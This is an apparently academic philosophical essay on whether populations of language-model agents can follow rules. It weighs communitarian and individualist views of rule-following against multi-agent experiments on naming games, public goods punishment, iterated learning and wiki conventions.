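A newcomer with a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%, even though its instructions encouraged it to join in and being left out lowered its accuracy. Replacing the small model with a stronger one, such as Claude Sonnet, barely changed how often the newcomer followed the norm. Adding a component that edited the newcomer's message to fit the group's apparent preferences helped a good deal, but results varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

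Further tests suggest that the improved newcomers were mostly copying. Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the agents also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's editing component wrote a rule requiring all four. Newcomers that followed the norm better generally copied more of these habits. Components that compared accepted messages with refused ones copied somewhat less, so the refusals provided some usable information.

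The researchers then limited each newcomer to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying takes more effort. The newcomers did not become more selective, and both their accuracy and their norm-following fell sharply. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the editing component, both fell by more than half.

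These newcomers could not reliably tell what the group enforced from what its members merely happened to do, which is the difference between London's escalators and those of the imagined city. But the task also made the rule hard to learn. "No response" did not show a newcomer what it had done wrong, and the newcomer could not ask, as a person probably would. The study is therefore better evidence about learning from silent exclusion than about whether agents can understand criticism.

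### Paying to punish

In the experiments so far, agents lost nothing by sanctioning others and sometimes gained from it. Economists use games in which players must give up money to punish someone, because a player who does so is more likely to care about what that person did.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to pay into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. An agent in a group of N members therefore earned:

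20 − its contribution + 1.6 × total contributions ÷ N

With seven members, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to that agent. Each agent therefore earns more by keeping its tokens, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes.

Before each round, the agents chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. For 1 token, an agent could either give another member 1 token or take 3 away. If six members contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by holding back. But if the other six each spend 1 token to punish it, it loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed.

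People who played the game this one is based on punished more than they rewarded, with a ratio of punishment to reward of 1.66. Every model had a ratio below 1. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and nearly always chose the group with sanctions, but their ratio was only 0.06. GPT-4o's was 0.00. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering generally had higher ratios, and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 0.88. Yet some of these reasoning models cooperated very little. Copies of o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of their decisions counted as free riding, which means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

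The Llama groups had no free riders, so the agents had little to punish, and the low ratio does not show that they would tolerate free riders. It does show that cooperation among these agents did not depend on much punishment. The researchers did not state a norm, so if the agents were enforcing one, they brought it from their training or formed it during play. They justified each decision in writing, but the other agents never saw the justifications, and the program changed the agents' labels every round. An agent that lost 3 tokens therefore had to guess what it was being punished for.

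Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, in a similar game. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 to each of them. In one version, an agent could then pay 1 token to remove 3 from another, who would not find out who had done it. Among people, the chance to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them slightly:

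| Model size, in billions of parameters | Change in final contribution when agents could punish | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

With three of the models, agents punished those who had contributed more. People in some societies do this too, often in revenge for being punished themselves. Revenge does not explain the agents' behaviour, because agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. With two of these models, agents already punished higher contributors in round 1, before anyone had been punished. Only agents running on the largest model tended to punish low contributors, as one would expect if they were enforcing a norm of contributing.

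Teo also varied what the prompt called the sanction. Some agents could "punish" others, while some could "charge" them a "fee" of the same size. Among people, a fee is the price of something permitted, which a punishment is not. The wording changed contributions for some models, but in no consistent direction. With the 7-billion-parameter model, final contributions were 16.0 tokens under fees and 12.6 under punishment. With the 14-billion-parameter model, they were 7.7 and 10.7.

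Nobody in Teo's game stated a norm, and the agents gave no reasons because they replied only with numbers. The results also need repeating, because changing the wording changed whom the agents punished, and the program counted unreadable replies as decisions not to punish. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, and its largest model behaved differently from the smaller ones, so the results may not hold for current models.

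### Punishing on someone else's behalf

A player in a public goods game has a stake in what the others contribute, so she may punish them to earn more later. To exclude this motive, economists let an uninvolved third party pay to punish. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a language-model agent judged 60 proposals for splitting $30 between two players it had not met. It earned $10 for accepting a split, and rejecting one came at a personal cost. Several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, often rejected unfair splits. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a similar game of 60 trials and also asked the models to report their emotions after seeing the split and after choosing.

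In both studies, software simulated the two players. The language model punished offenders, but no offender could take the punishment as criticism, dispute it or do better next time. The norm also didn't come from a group of agents. Models are trained on a great deal of text about fair shares, so rejecting a split of $28 to $2 may show only that they have learned how people judge such cases.

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated, with AI agents, a human experiment in which people sent more money to someone they had seen pay to punish a selfish player. When the agents had no individual personalities, they all punished. Punishment fell by 16% when the decision was private, so part of it seems to have been for show, as it is with people. But when other agents then decided how far to trust these players, they ignored whether a player had punished,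 unless the prompt told them to consider their partner's past behaviour. One would expect agents that cared about the norm to think better of those that had paid to uphold it.

### How to tell correction from conditioning

A dog that has touched an electric fence stays away from it without thinking that it did anything wrong. The shock has conditioned the dog, meaning that its behaviour changed because of what followed, whether or not it took the shock as a sign of a mistake. Kusch holds that conditioned behaviour cannot be rule-following, because a rule is something one can deliberately break. A change in behaviour after a penalty could therefore come from either correction or conditioning. The experiments above mostly measured how much agents punished or conformed, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

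An agent's willingness to use its own resources to punish a breach that affects another would be better evidence if the agents had adopted the rule among themselves. In the earlier example of five agents with a repair log, suppose one agent removes the date from another's entry. A third agent, which never uses that entry, can spend part of its own budget to penalise the offender. The experimenter should keep the third agent's decision private, so that it gains no reputation by punishing. She should also test breaches and damage separately. In some trials the missing date would do no harm, and in others an agent would do as much damage as a harmful breach without breaking any rule. If the third agent reacts to harmless breaches and overlooks damage that breaks no rule, it is responding to the rule. If it reacts to damage whether or not a rule was broken, it may only dislike losses.

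A group that follows a rule should also be able to distinguish a slip from a proposal to change the rule. Suppose one agent forgets to date a spelling correction, and another leaves the date out and explains that dates on such small changes clutter the log. Members who treat dating as a standard would add the missing date to the first entry, but they would have to accept or reject the second agent's argument. Agents in the naming game can't make this distinction, because an agent that chooses Q by mistake and one that wants others to adopt Q both send only the letter Q. Williams said that nothing in Crusoe's situation separates correcting a mistake from changing the rule. Agents that can ask one another what they meant are better placed than Crusoe, provided that the answer affects what they do next.

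An agent that accepts criticism for forgetting the date should add it, date its later corrections, and object when other agents, including its critic, make the same mistake. This behaviour is better evidence of acceptance than an apology, which the agent could have copied from human ones. The experimenter should also have an agent complain that an entry lacks a date when the date is there. If the criticised agent apologises anyway and adds a second date, it is responding to complaints and not to the rule.

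## Whether a whole community can be mistaken

If one of the five agents with the repair log forgets a date, another can object. If all five forget, nobody objects, and a communitarian has to say whether anything has gone wrong. Communitarians argue that a solitary person has no standard to meet, because whatever seems right to her is right. It is hard to see how a community is better off if whatever seems right to it is right.

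### The same problem for many as for one

Blackburn raised this difficulty against Kripke. His argument runs as follows:

1. Everything a person has done with the word "plus" fits more than one rule, such as plus and quus.
2. If she therefore follows neither rule rather than the other, no answer to a new sum is correct for her.
3. Everything a whole community has done with the word also fits more than one rule, because the community has done only finitely many sums too.
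4. So the community follows neither rule rather than the other, and no answer to a new sum is correct for its members.

Blackburn thinks that Kripke underrates dispositions, so he does not accept the sceptical conclusion about individuals. But he argues that anyone who does accept it must also accept it about communities. He imagines a "thoroughly Goodmanned community", named after the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented predicates that match ordinary ones in all past cases but diverge from them later. The members of this community have understood the same explanations and examples differently, but no sum they have done so far has revealed the difference. One of them will say 5 when she first meets 68 + 57, and another will diverge at a number that nobody has tried. Until then they teach and correct one another just as we do. Blackburn asks what makes it true that we are not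 like them.

Blackburn considers whether mutual support could supply the standard, as it might in an orchestra. Suppose the players have no scores and no memory of how a piece should go, so that a player on her own could not play a wrong note. If most of the instruments are playing notes from the chord of C major, a player who hits C sharp is wrong by the orchestra's standards, and the others can criticise her. Blackburn thinks judgements are different, because if everyone else suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 = 5, a person who went on saying 125 would still be right.

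In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian reaches a similar conclusion by considering mistakes. Someone who means horse by "horse" is disposed to apply the word to horses and, on a dark enough night, to certain cows. If her word meant whatever she was disposed to apply it to, it would mean "horse or cow", and she could never misapply it. Anyone who explains meaning by dispositions therefore needs a way to pick out the correct ones. Communitarians propose that a person's correct dispositions are those that agree with her community's. They cannot also require the community's dispositions to be correct, because they would then need a way to pick out the correct ones, which is the original problem.

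The proposal works when one person makes a mistake that others would not. But Boghossian objects that a cow that can fool one person in the dark could also fool 17,000 people just like her, because bad light and good disguises affect similar minds in similar ways. The whole community is then disposed to call the cow "horse", and the communitarian has to conclude that "horse" means "horse or cow". The same problem arises for any word for things that have convincing lookalikes. A communitarian could consider only what people would say in good conditions, but then Boghossian sees no obvious reason to mention other people, since one could equally well consider what a single person would say in those conditions.

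Some communitarians answer with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each of five people independently identifies an animal correctly 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time, and larger groups do better. A majority can therefore correct individual members' mistakes. But the theorem helps only if each member is right more often than not. If the light is so poor that each is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right about 16% of the time, which is worse than one person. Boghossian's cows are animals that people tend to misidentify, so counting votes does not help.

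Language models also make mistakes together, as the test on Colombian law showed. If Blackburn and Boghossian are right, agreement cannot determine what is correct among either machines or people. Their argument therefore cannot show that people can form a rule-following community and machines cannot. To show that, a philosopher would have to name something that human communities have besides agreement and show that machines lack it.

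### A population that changed its letter

As part of their tests with committed minorities, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave 24 Llama 3.1 agents a record containing only matches on Q. The whole population abandoned that convention and moved to M, although no committed agents had joined it.

Their measurements of agents with shorter memories suggest how this happened. An agent that had matched on Q twice still occasionally said M, and a partner that received this M would usually switch to it and pass it on. An agent that had matched on M twice was only about a tenth as likely to say Q. The agents in the actual test remembered five interactions instead of two, so these measurements show the direction of the change but not its speed.

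One could say that all 24 agents made a mistake, replaced one rule with another, or never had a rule. The case for a mistake is weak. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that error is undefined in this game, where any letter on the list is a plausible answer. The agents had also never agreed on Q. The researchers wrote the records of agreement, so the agents had no earlier decision of their own to depart from.

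An account that identifies correctness with the community's actual dispositions would rule out a mistake for a worse reason. The agents were disposed from the start to drift towards M, so on this account their standard was always "say Q for a while, then M", and they met it. Any change would count as correct as long as the members were disposed to make it together.

### How communitarians reply

Kripke can accept much of Blackburn's argument, because he never claimed that a community supplies the fact that an individual lacks. He only describes when people may assert that someone means plus. Smith may say it of Jones as long as their answers agree. Someone who judged the agents this way from within their practice would call a stray M a lapse while nearly everyone said Q, and a stray Q a lapse after the change. She would never have grounds for saying that all 24 had lapsed. But no agent judges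 another this way, so Kripke's account describes, at most, what a person watching the game could say about it.

Boghossian has two objections to this reply. If Kripke only describes how people attribute meaning, then he can show at most that our language depends on a community, not that every possible language must. Boghossian also doubts that people attribute meaning by comparing answers. If Smith knows that he is drunk, he will not insist that Jones agree with him before crediting Jones with addition. Smith's own answers matter only when they are reliable, so he really requires that Jones has usually given the sum, and this condition involves only Jones.

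The objection about drunkenness is convincing for arithmetic but does not apply to the naming game. Smith can ask whether Jones gave the correct sum regardless of what anyone else says, but nobody can tell whether an agent said the right letter without finding out what the other agents say. The game resembles Blackburn's orchestra, in which the standard is harmony with the other players. Blackburn is right that mutual support cannot make a sum correct, but it might make a letter correct, provided the agents treat harmony as something they owe one another.

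Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, accepted that a whole community cannot go wrong. In a passage from 1980 that Boghossian quotes, he wrote that an individual's use of language is correct or incorrect only by the authority of the community's agreement, and that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet". On this view, a single agent that says M while the others say Q is wrong, but if all 24 agents have moved to M, none of them is wrong. Languages change in a similar way. "Nice" once meant foolish, and the speakers who first used it for something pleasant may have misused it, but English speakers who use it that way today are not mistaken.

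Wright's view is much harder to accept for horses, since a cow does not become a horse when everyone mistakes it for one. Boghossian concedes that a communitarian can offer agreement as a replacement for our ordinary idea of truth without claiming that the two are the same. He also grants that agreement usually gives people some reason to accept a judgement, as long as those who agree did not collude. But he objects that the replacement still gives almost every word the wrong meaning. He adds that Wright's later writings suggest Wright no longer holds the view.

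### Wrong by whose lights?

Brandom denies that the community as a whole decides what is correct. He starts from individuals who keep track of what others are committed to and compare it with what they accept themselves. Suppose everyone in a village thinks there is a horse in a dark field, and then Ana goes over with a lamp and sees a cow. She can now say of the cow that her neighbours believe it to be a horse. This attributes one commitment to them and commits Ana herself to the claim that the animal is a cow. In her view they are all wrong, and a vote would not change that. Ana may be wrong too, and somebody else can assess her in the same way. The villagers therefore share the distinction between what is right and what people take to be right, even when they disagree about which claims are right.

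In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom adds that perception and action can leave people with incompatible commitments, as when Ana, who called the animal a horse an hour ago, sees its horns. He claims that this produces an intelligible notion of objectivity, but admits that there is plenty of room to dispute whether it is objective enough. According to *Brandom's Pragmatist Inferentialism and the Problem of Objectivity*, he has to explain how people can make claims while knowing that the truth of those claims does not depend on anyone asserting them. A critic may say that Ana has merely added one more opinion to the village's. Brandom's best answer is probably that nobody can step outside the practice of assessing one another's claims. When we say that the villagers would have been wrong even if Ana had stayed at home, we are assessing them just as she did.

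The agents in the naming game make no such assessments. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe each agent as an external observer who has to forecast the game's next round. Brandom would therefore have reason to say that the agents broke no rule when they moved to M, because they never treated Q as a rule.

Kusch defends the community differently, with a point he takes from the philosopher Donna Summerfield. A community as a whole may have no gap between what seems right and what is right, but each of its members does, because the others can reject what she does. Picturing the community as a single person makes Blackburn's objection appear stronger than it is. The Goodmanned community does not trouble Kusch either, at least if one applies what he says about his running rule. If members give a rule its content by deciding new cases, this community has no hidden disagreement about 68 + 57. Its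 members will disagree when they reach that sum, and they may or may not settle the matter then.

This shows that the members of a community differ from the man with the diary, who had nobody to contradict him. It does not help with the cow, because nobody in the village would contradict anybody. Kusch also criticises Brandom's account of objectivity, and the two differ most clearly over mistakes that nobody else will admit. According to a review of his book *Knowledge by Agreement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kusch holds that a community's local norms are the only epistemic standards there are, and that people have knowledge exactly when their group agrees. On this view, if the village refuses to listen to Ana, she does not know that the animal is a cow. On Brandom's view she can still be right, which seems the better description.

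Kusch's view is more plausible for rules like his own about morning runs. Suppose he and his wife both skip their runs for a month and neither complains. If they then say they have been lazy, they still accept the rule and have both been breaking it. If they see nothing wrong with having skipped the runs, they have dropped the rule. So a whole group can go wrong even when a rule rests only on its members' agreement, as long as they later hold themselves to what they agreed.

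The Llama agents could not have regarded M as either a lapse or an improvement, because after five matches on M an agent's record no longer contains any trace of Q. The change would count as a new rule only if the agents treated M as a standard once they had reached it, and the game gives no sign that they did. The most accurate description is that one regularity replaced another. Agents with a longer record might behave differently. An experimenter could show them the old matches on Q and see whether they go back to Q, defend the change or continue with M without comment.

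### When a word answers to things

A signal that stands for a state of the world can also be wrong because the world is not in that state, even if the whole community agrees that it is. Imagine 24 warehouse robots that send Q when a door is open and M when it is closed. If they all swap the two letters at once, as senders and as receivers, they have changed their code but communicate just as well. Now suppose that they keep the code, but glare at night makes closed doors look open to their cameras. Every robot sends Q about a closed door, every other robot agrees, and they drive into it. They have all followed the code, and stronger agreement would not correct their mistake about the door.

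A sceptic could say that the robots made no mistake, because Q has always meant "open, or closed at night". Blackburn replies that even a calculator can be disposed to withdraw an answer and substitute another. He suggests that someone means by "+" the function that matches the answers she would keep after investigation. If robots that touch the door withdraw Q and send M, they treat the earlier signal as a misapplication. If they touch the door and still send Q, the sceptic's reading fits them better. This test cannot reveal an error that would survive every investigation. Blackburn also thinks that dispositions can only select which rule someone means, and do not explain what it is to be faithful to that rule.

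A single robot can touch a door too, so the test seems to support the individualist. The philosopher Grant Gillett gives a similar example of a boy who grows up alone on an island and keeps dried fruit in pots he has dyed red. One day his brain changes so that he no longer sees red properly. He finds no red pots and behaves as if the fruit were gone. Then he bleeds an animal, and the odd colour of the blood lets him find out that the fault lies in his eyes. Gillett concludes that someone can discover alone that what seemed right was not. Kusch replies that failing to find fruit is merely a disappointment, and that anybody who can reason from the colour of blood to a defect in his own eyesight must already have the concept of a mistake.

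Kusch's reply reasonably explains where the boy could have got the concept, but it does not show that he could not use it alone once he had it. The reply also applies to the robots. A collision damages them whether or not they regard Q as wrong, and they could respond by driving more slowly at night without ever correcting a signal. Other robots could then help without relying on majority verdicts. One might blame the camera and another the code, and they could send a third to the door in daylight to find out. The networks in the signalling games could not check like this, because the receiver never saw the state the signal was about. Even robots that can check would have to treat a bad result as a reason to look for the error, which is why the American philosopher John Haugeland made commitment to standards central to his account of objectivity.

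## Teaching, shared reactions and something at stake

A robot that looks for the source of a wrong signal already treats some signals as mistakes, and communitarians have to explain how any group came to do this. If only members of a rule-following group can follow rules, then nobody could follow one before such a group existed, yet a group follows rules only if its members do. Kusch's remark about rugby helps a little by suggesting that several people can start together. But the inventors of rugby already followed many other rules, so their example does not show how creatures that followed none could start.

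In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit tries to show how creatures that do not yet follow rules could come to do so. He imagines "humanoids" who are otherwise like us and asks what they would probably do, given abilities that psychologists already ascribe to human beings. David Lewis explained conventions similarly, starting with people who have none and only want to get past each other on the road.

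### From pigeons to apprentices

Pettit is mainly interested in words that a speaker cannot define. Some words have definitions, but definitions use other words, so a speaker eventually reaches words she cannot define. Someone who judges that a coat is red has no formula to consult. To follow a rule for "red", she must consciously try to use the word only for red things, and must realise that she could get it wrong. Usually she uses the word out of habit and corrects herself only when something seems wrong, like a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way until one strays. For example, if she bites into what she took for a tomato and it tastes spicy, she will stop and wonder whether it is a pepper.

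The humanoids start with an ability that pigeons also have, which Pettit calls sensitisation. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors soon pecks at triangular doors of any colour. Pettit accepts that the pigeon believes each such door to be triangular, and would say the same of a simple robot. But the pigeon cannot think about triangles in general, so it cannot try to peck only at triangles.

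Acting together takes the humanoids further. People who see a swimmer in trouble may form a chain into the water, and children between one and three already build towers together. To plan a hunt for one kind of animal, the humanoids have to think about that kind, and each has to assume that the others can recognise it too. A word for it, such as "tigroo", will help. Suppose that one of them says "tigroo" and another disagrees. Neither has any reason yet to think that anyone has made a mistake, and they may call off the hunt. Each applies the word to whatever strikes him as a tigroo. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, Pettit compares this to a game that the player cannot lose.

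Teaching changes how they respond to disagreement. A mother who teaches her son to recognise tigroos assumes that there is one kind of animal for both to recognise and that he can learn to recognise it. If they later disagree about an animal, both will suspect that one of them has made a mistake, perhaps because he was too far away or her eyesight is failing. They can ask others, and whoever is in the minority will usually give way. Pettit stresses that this person gives way to identify the animal correctly, not just to agree with the others, so the majority can also be wrong. He mentions a recent suggestion that whole generations failed to see violet, which would explain why it only began to appear in paintings in the 1860s.

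The philosopher Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's story may be circular, because it assumes the rule-following it is meant to explain. The worry is reasonable, because young children protest when a partner does not roll the ball back. They seem to hold her to a standard at a stage when, on Pettit's account, nobody yet treats disagreement as a mistake. Pettit's best defence is that these practices can start in a cruder form. He cites Kim Sterelny, who argues that early humans left tools and half-finished tools where the young could play with them, long before anyone trained apprentices. Nobody has to correct a child who finds out that a blunt stone does not cut. If teaching began like this, Pettit can avoid the circle, but he still has to explain how surprise at a partner turned into criticism of her.

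The story also fits some mistakes better than others. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 sees the numbers clearly. His teacher would probably conclude that he had never learned the pattern she had in mind. For most pupils to learn it, they must already be sensitised in much the same way as their teachers.

### What newcomers learn from other agents

Neural networks can clearly learn to respond to classes of things, as the pigeon can. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) trained populations in which a speaker sends one of 100 symbols and a listener has to work out which picture it refers to. When the pictures were photographs of celebrities, the agents came to use one symbol for young, smiling, blond faces and another for grey-haired men. They responded to these classes, but nothing suggests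 that they could think about a class apart from the faces in front of them.

Language-model agents can at least talk about classes and plan together. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), 12 agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent had 10 tokens per round, and in some versions the group discussed what to contribute. Over time, the agents made fewer counterproposals and agreed almost every time, which looks like joint planning.

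After each round, the researchers also asked every agent privately what contribution was typical and what contribution was acceptable. In the version with discussion and a choice of partners, the standard deviation of the answers fell from 0.99 tokens in the first three rounds to 0.13 in the last three for the typical contribution, and from 1.04 to 0.37 for the acceptable one. The agents therefore treated the two questions differently, and they agreed less about what one ought to give than about what others gave. Agents that gave less than they called acceptable tended to give more in the next round, by about 0.21 tokens for each token of shortfall.

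This resembles an agent correcting itself, but the questions may have helped create the standard. The program put each agent's answers into that agent's later prompts, and just asking the questions raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. When a GPT-4o-mini agent gave less than it had called acceptable, the shortfall had almost no effect on its next contribution.

Researchers often study teaching through iterated learning, in which a learner sees part of an older agent's language and then teaches the next learner. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) describes how many newer versions alternate between two phases. In one, the agents use their language to solve a task, and in the other, a newly created agent learns the language by imitation.

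Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) tried this with copies of Llama 3 70B in *Searching for Structure*. They invented random words, such as "watopo", for 27 groups of one, two or three coloured shapes, and gave the first two agents the words for 15 of them. The agents practised the words, used them to pick out the right group from several, and then named all 27 groups. The next pair received part of the word list one of them had produced. The researchers ran six such chains of eight generations each.

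First-generation agents often failed to reproduce a word even though it was in their prompt. After one generation, the words were much easier to copy. But communication did not improve over the generations, and the share of distinct words fell from 71% to 52%. In one early code, "wipisu" already meant both a single orange shape and a single blue shape of the same kind, so a listener could not tell which colour the speaker meant.

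These newcomers were mostly just exposed to the code. While they communicated, they saw a 1 or a 0 next to each item, which showed whether the last exchange about it had succeeded. Like the reward in the signalling games, a 0 did not show which agent had made the mistake. The program then recorded the speaker's word, whatever it was, as the new word for that item, so a speaker's mistake went straight into the vocabulary. No agent ever pointed out that earlier agents had used a different word.

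Toquebiau and colleagues came closer to correction with a game in which the program shows a listener the right picture after it picks the wrong one. They let populations of 100 agents develop a code for colours, then added a newcomer that only listened. The newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95% success if the older agents had never learned to imitate one another's choice of symbols. It needed fewer than 5,000 if the older agents had learned to imitate strongly, because they then used fewer symbols, and more consistently.

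But the program itself corrected the newcomer, and it treated the speaker as right whatever the speaker said. Speakers choose their symbols partly at random, so they sometimes send an odd one. If the listener then guesses wrong, the program adjusts the listener to understand the odd symbol and, in the versions with imitation, to use it as well, while the speaker stays the same. These speakers never have to withdraw anything they said, unlike Pettit's teacher, who could find out that she herself had misjudged the animal.

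Toquebiau and colleagues also found that agents can communicate well without a shared code. They compared populations whose members took turns as speaker and listener with those whose members kept one role. For populations of ten, the table shows how often listeners chose correctly and how likely two speakers were to use the same symbol for the same scene.

| Pictures | Taking turns: correct | Taking turns: same symbol | Fixed roles: correct | Fixed roles: same symbol |
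|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 99% | 93% | 97% | 6% |
| Objects in photographs | 100% | 94% | 98% | 2% |
| Celebrity faces | 97% | 83% | 89% | 14% |
| Everyday scenes | 97% | 82% | 83% | 10% |

With fixed roles, the listeners learned how each speaker used the symbols. Training the listeners to imitate the speakers raised the figure for faces from 14% to only 19%. These speakers resemble humanoids who each play their own game of spotting tigroos. Campbell says Kripke's solution allows that rules need interaction but not shared meanings. Someone who holds that view may not regard the differences between speakers as a defect. But two speakers who use different symbols for the same face have no reason to think that either is mistaken.

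In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), 12 agents played a game over ten generations in which they could donate resources to one another. Between generations, six new agents joined and wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. The newcomers could learn from the older strategies, but this was more like reading a handbook than having a teacher.

In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied newcomers outside the laboratory. Agents that each lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards left notes for one another on a public wiki. Only 6% of the pieces that made up their usernames had not appeared in an earlier username. The agents also chose between expressions such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. A newcomer's chance of using an expression on a page rose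 roughly in proportion to how often it already appeared there. When the page and recent edits elsewhere on the wiki favoured different expressions, the newcomer followed the page 72% of the time.

These conventions outlasted the agents because the pages remained. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the patterns with simple models in which agents copy what they see and occasionally write something else. Copying is therefore enough to explain the patterns, though agents may also have corrected one another. The researchers point out that a human group usually includes people who remember how things were before a convention. Nobody on the wiki could have told a newcomer that the old way was right.

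None of these experiments lets a newcomer and an experienced agent find out which of them is mistaken. Researchers could make this possible by showing both agents the same picture but secretly blurring one agent's copy. They could then observe whether agents that disagree ask each other what they can see or bring in a third agent, and whether the experienced agent ever gives way when it has the blurred copy. Language-model agents could at least discuss such a disagreement, and if the outcome changed how they used the word afterwards, they would have taken Pettit's last step.

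### Agreement in form of life

Teaching by example works only if learners respond to examples in similar ways. Wittgenstein compares the pupil who goes wrong at 1000 to someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Pointing again will not help him.

Wittgenstein seems to have this kind of agreement in mind in remarks 241 and 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. An imaginary critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true and false. Wittgenstein answers that people say true and false things but agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in form of life, not in opinions. He adds that people who communicate must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. His example is measuring. Two carpenters may define a metre in the same way, but if they hardly ever got the same length for the same table, we would not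 say they were measuring it. Without a good deal of agreement there would be no such thing as measuring, and so no such thing as measuring wrongly, but the length of the table still isn't decided by what most carpenters say it is.

Philosophers disagree about what a form of life is. On a biological reading, it is what human beings share by nature. Remark 25 supports this, because it says that giving orders, asking questions and chatting belong to our natural history as much as walking and eating do. On a cultural reading, a form of life consists of shared activities, so there can be many of them. Remark 19 supports this reading, because it mentions a language of only orders and reports in battle and says that to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell thought that the expression has both senses. Eating with a fork is a cultural difference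 between people who use forks and people who use chopsticks, but it also separates people from birds, which peck at their food.

If the biological reading requires human nature in particular, it excludes machines by definition. But it also excludes intelligent aliens, and it does not explain why being human should matter. The obvious explanation is that people need similar natural reactions to learn from one another's examples, but machines can have similar reactions too. Copies of one model probably react more alike than any two people do, and Vera's agents easily learned words for things that their shared image network represented as similar. A biological case for excluding machines must therefore rest on something other than similar reactions, such as hunger, pain or the need for company.

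The cultural reading does not exclude machines by definition, so whether agents have a form of life depends on what they do together. The agents in the naming game only match letters. The agents on the wiki did more, since they looked up figures and left notes that other agents could use, and "R4" helped a reader find the right note.

Wittgenstein invites us to treat the builder's four words for building stones as a complete language, and even as the whole language of a tribe, which suggests that very little may be enough. His pupil Rush Rhees disagreed. He could imagine people with very few words, but not people who spoke only to give these orders at work and never said anything at home. He thought that without a life outside work, they would not be speaking a language at all. His objection applies equally to agents that exist only for one task, but it would be weaker against agents that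 used the same words for many purposes over a long time.

### Caring whether the standard is met

In 1979 John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence "is that computers don't give a damn". He developed this idea in "Truth and Rule-Following", the last essay in *Having Thought* (1998), often using chess as an example. If a chess player notices one of her pawns on her own back row, where the rules never allow it to be, she will look again, ask whether someone has knocked the board, or suspect her opponent of cheating, rather than simply play on. If pieces kept turning up in impossible places and nobody could find out why, she would eventually have to give up the game. For Haugeland, following a rule requires this insistence that the standard be met, and people insist on it because they care about what they are doing.

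Haugeland thought that each player has to make this commitment for herself. He did not think of it as a duty that players owe one another. So if a single agent cannot follow rules because it does not care about anything, adding more agents like it will not help.

Agents whose score exists only in a prompt seem to fail Haugeland's test. An agent in the naming game can't spend its points on anything, and a loss of 50 points disappears from its record after five more interactions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that their agents let words become ambiguous partly because a score of 0 in the prompt put too little pressure on them to make themselves understood. A child who asks for water and gets sand is still thirsty, and so will soon try another word.

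The agents in Muralidharan and colleagues' study had slightly more to lose, because they rated one another and an agent with poor ratings was less likely to be chosen for a group. But the ratings hardly affected how much agents contributed after giving less than the others, while discussion had a much larger effect. The agents may not have understood how ratings affected their chances of being chosen, but they seem to have responded more to what others said than to what they could lose.

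A defender of the agents can reply that it is enough for the score to matter within the task. Monopoly money is worthless outside the game, but people who play Monopoly still follow its rules. In the same way, the score might matter to an agent that uses it to decide what to do. But Monopoly players care about the game for reasons outside it, such as wanting to beat their friends or spend an evening with them. Adjusting one's behaviour to keep a number at a certain level is not enough to make the number matter. Pettit notes that an air-conditioning system controls the temperature of a room in this sense, and nobody thinks it cares whether the room is too hot.

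The reply is more convincing if we describe caring by what it leads someone to do. The chess player looks for an explanation when something impossible happens, refuses to let it pass, and will give up other things she wants to put it right. An agent could do all this too, and one could then say it cares about the standard in the sense that matters for rule-following, even if it feels nothing. Haugeland might answer that the agent is only imitating someone who cares. But we also rely largely on what people do, especially what they give up, to judge whether they care.

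Haugeland's condition may also be too strict for people. A bored clerk who stamps the date on letters may not care whether the dates are right, but if he stamps the wrong one, he has still made a mistake, and he knows it. It seems enough that somebody cares about the practice and that the clerk is accountable to them. If so, only some members of a population of agents would need to care.

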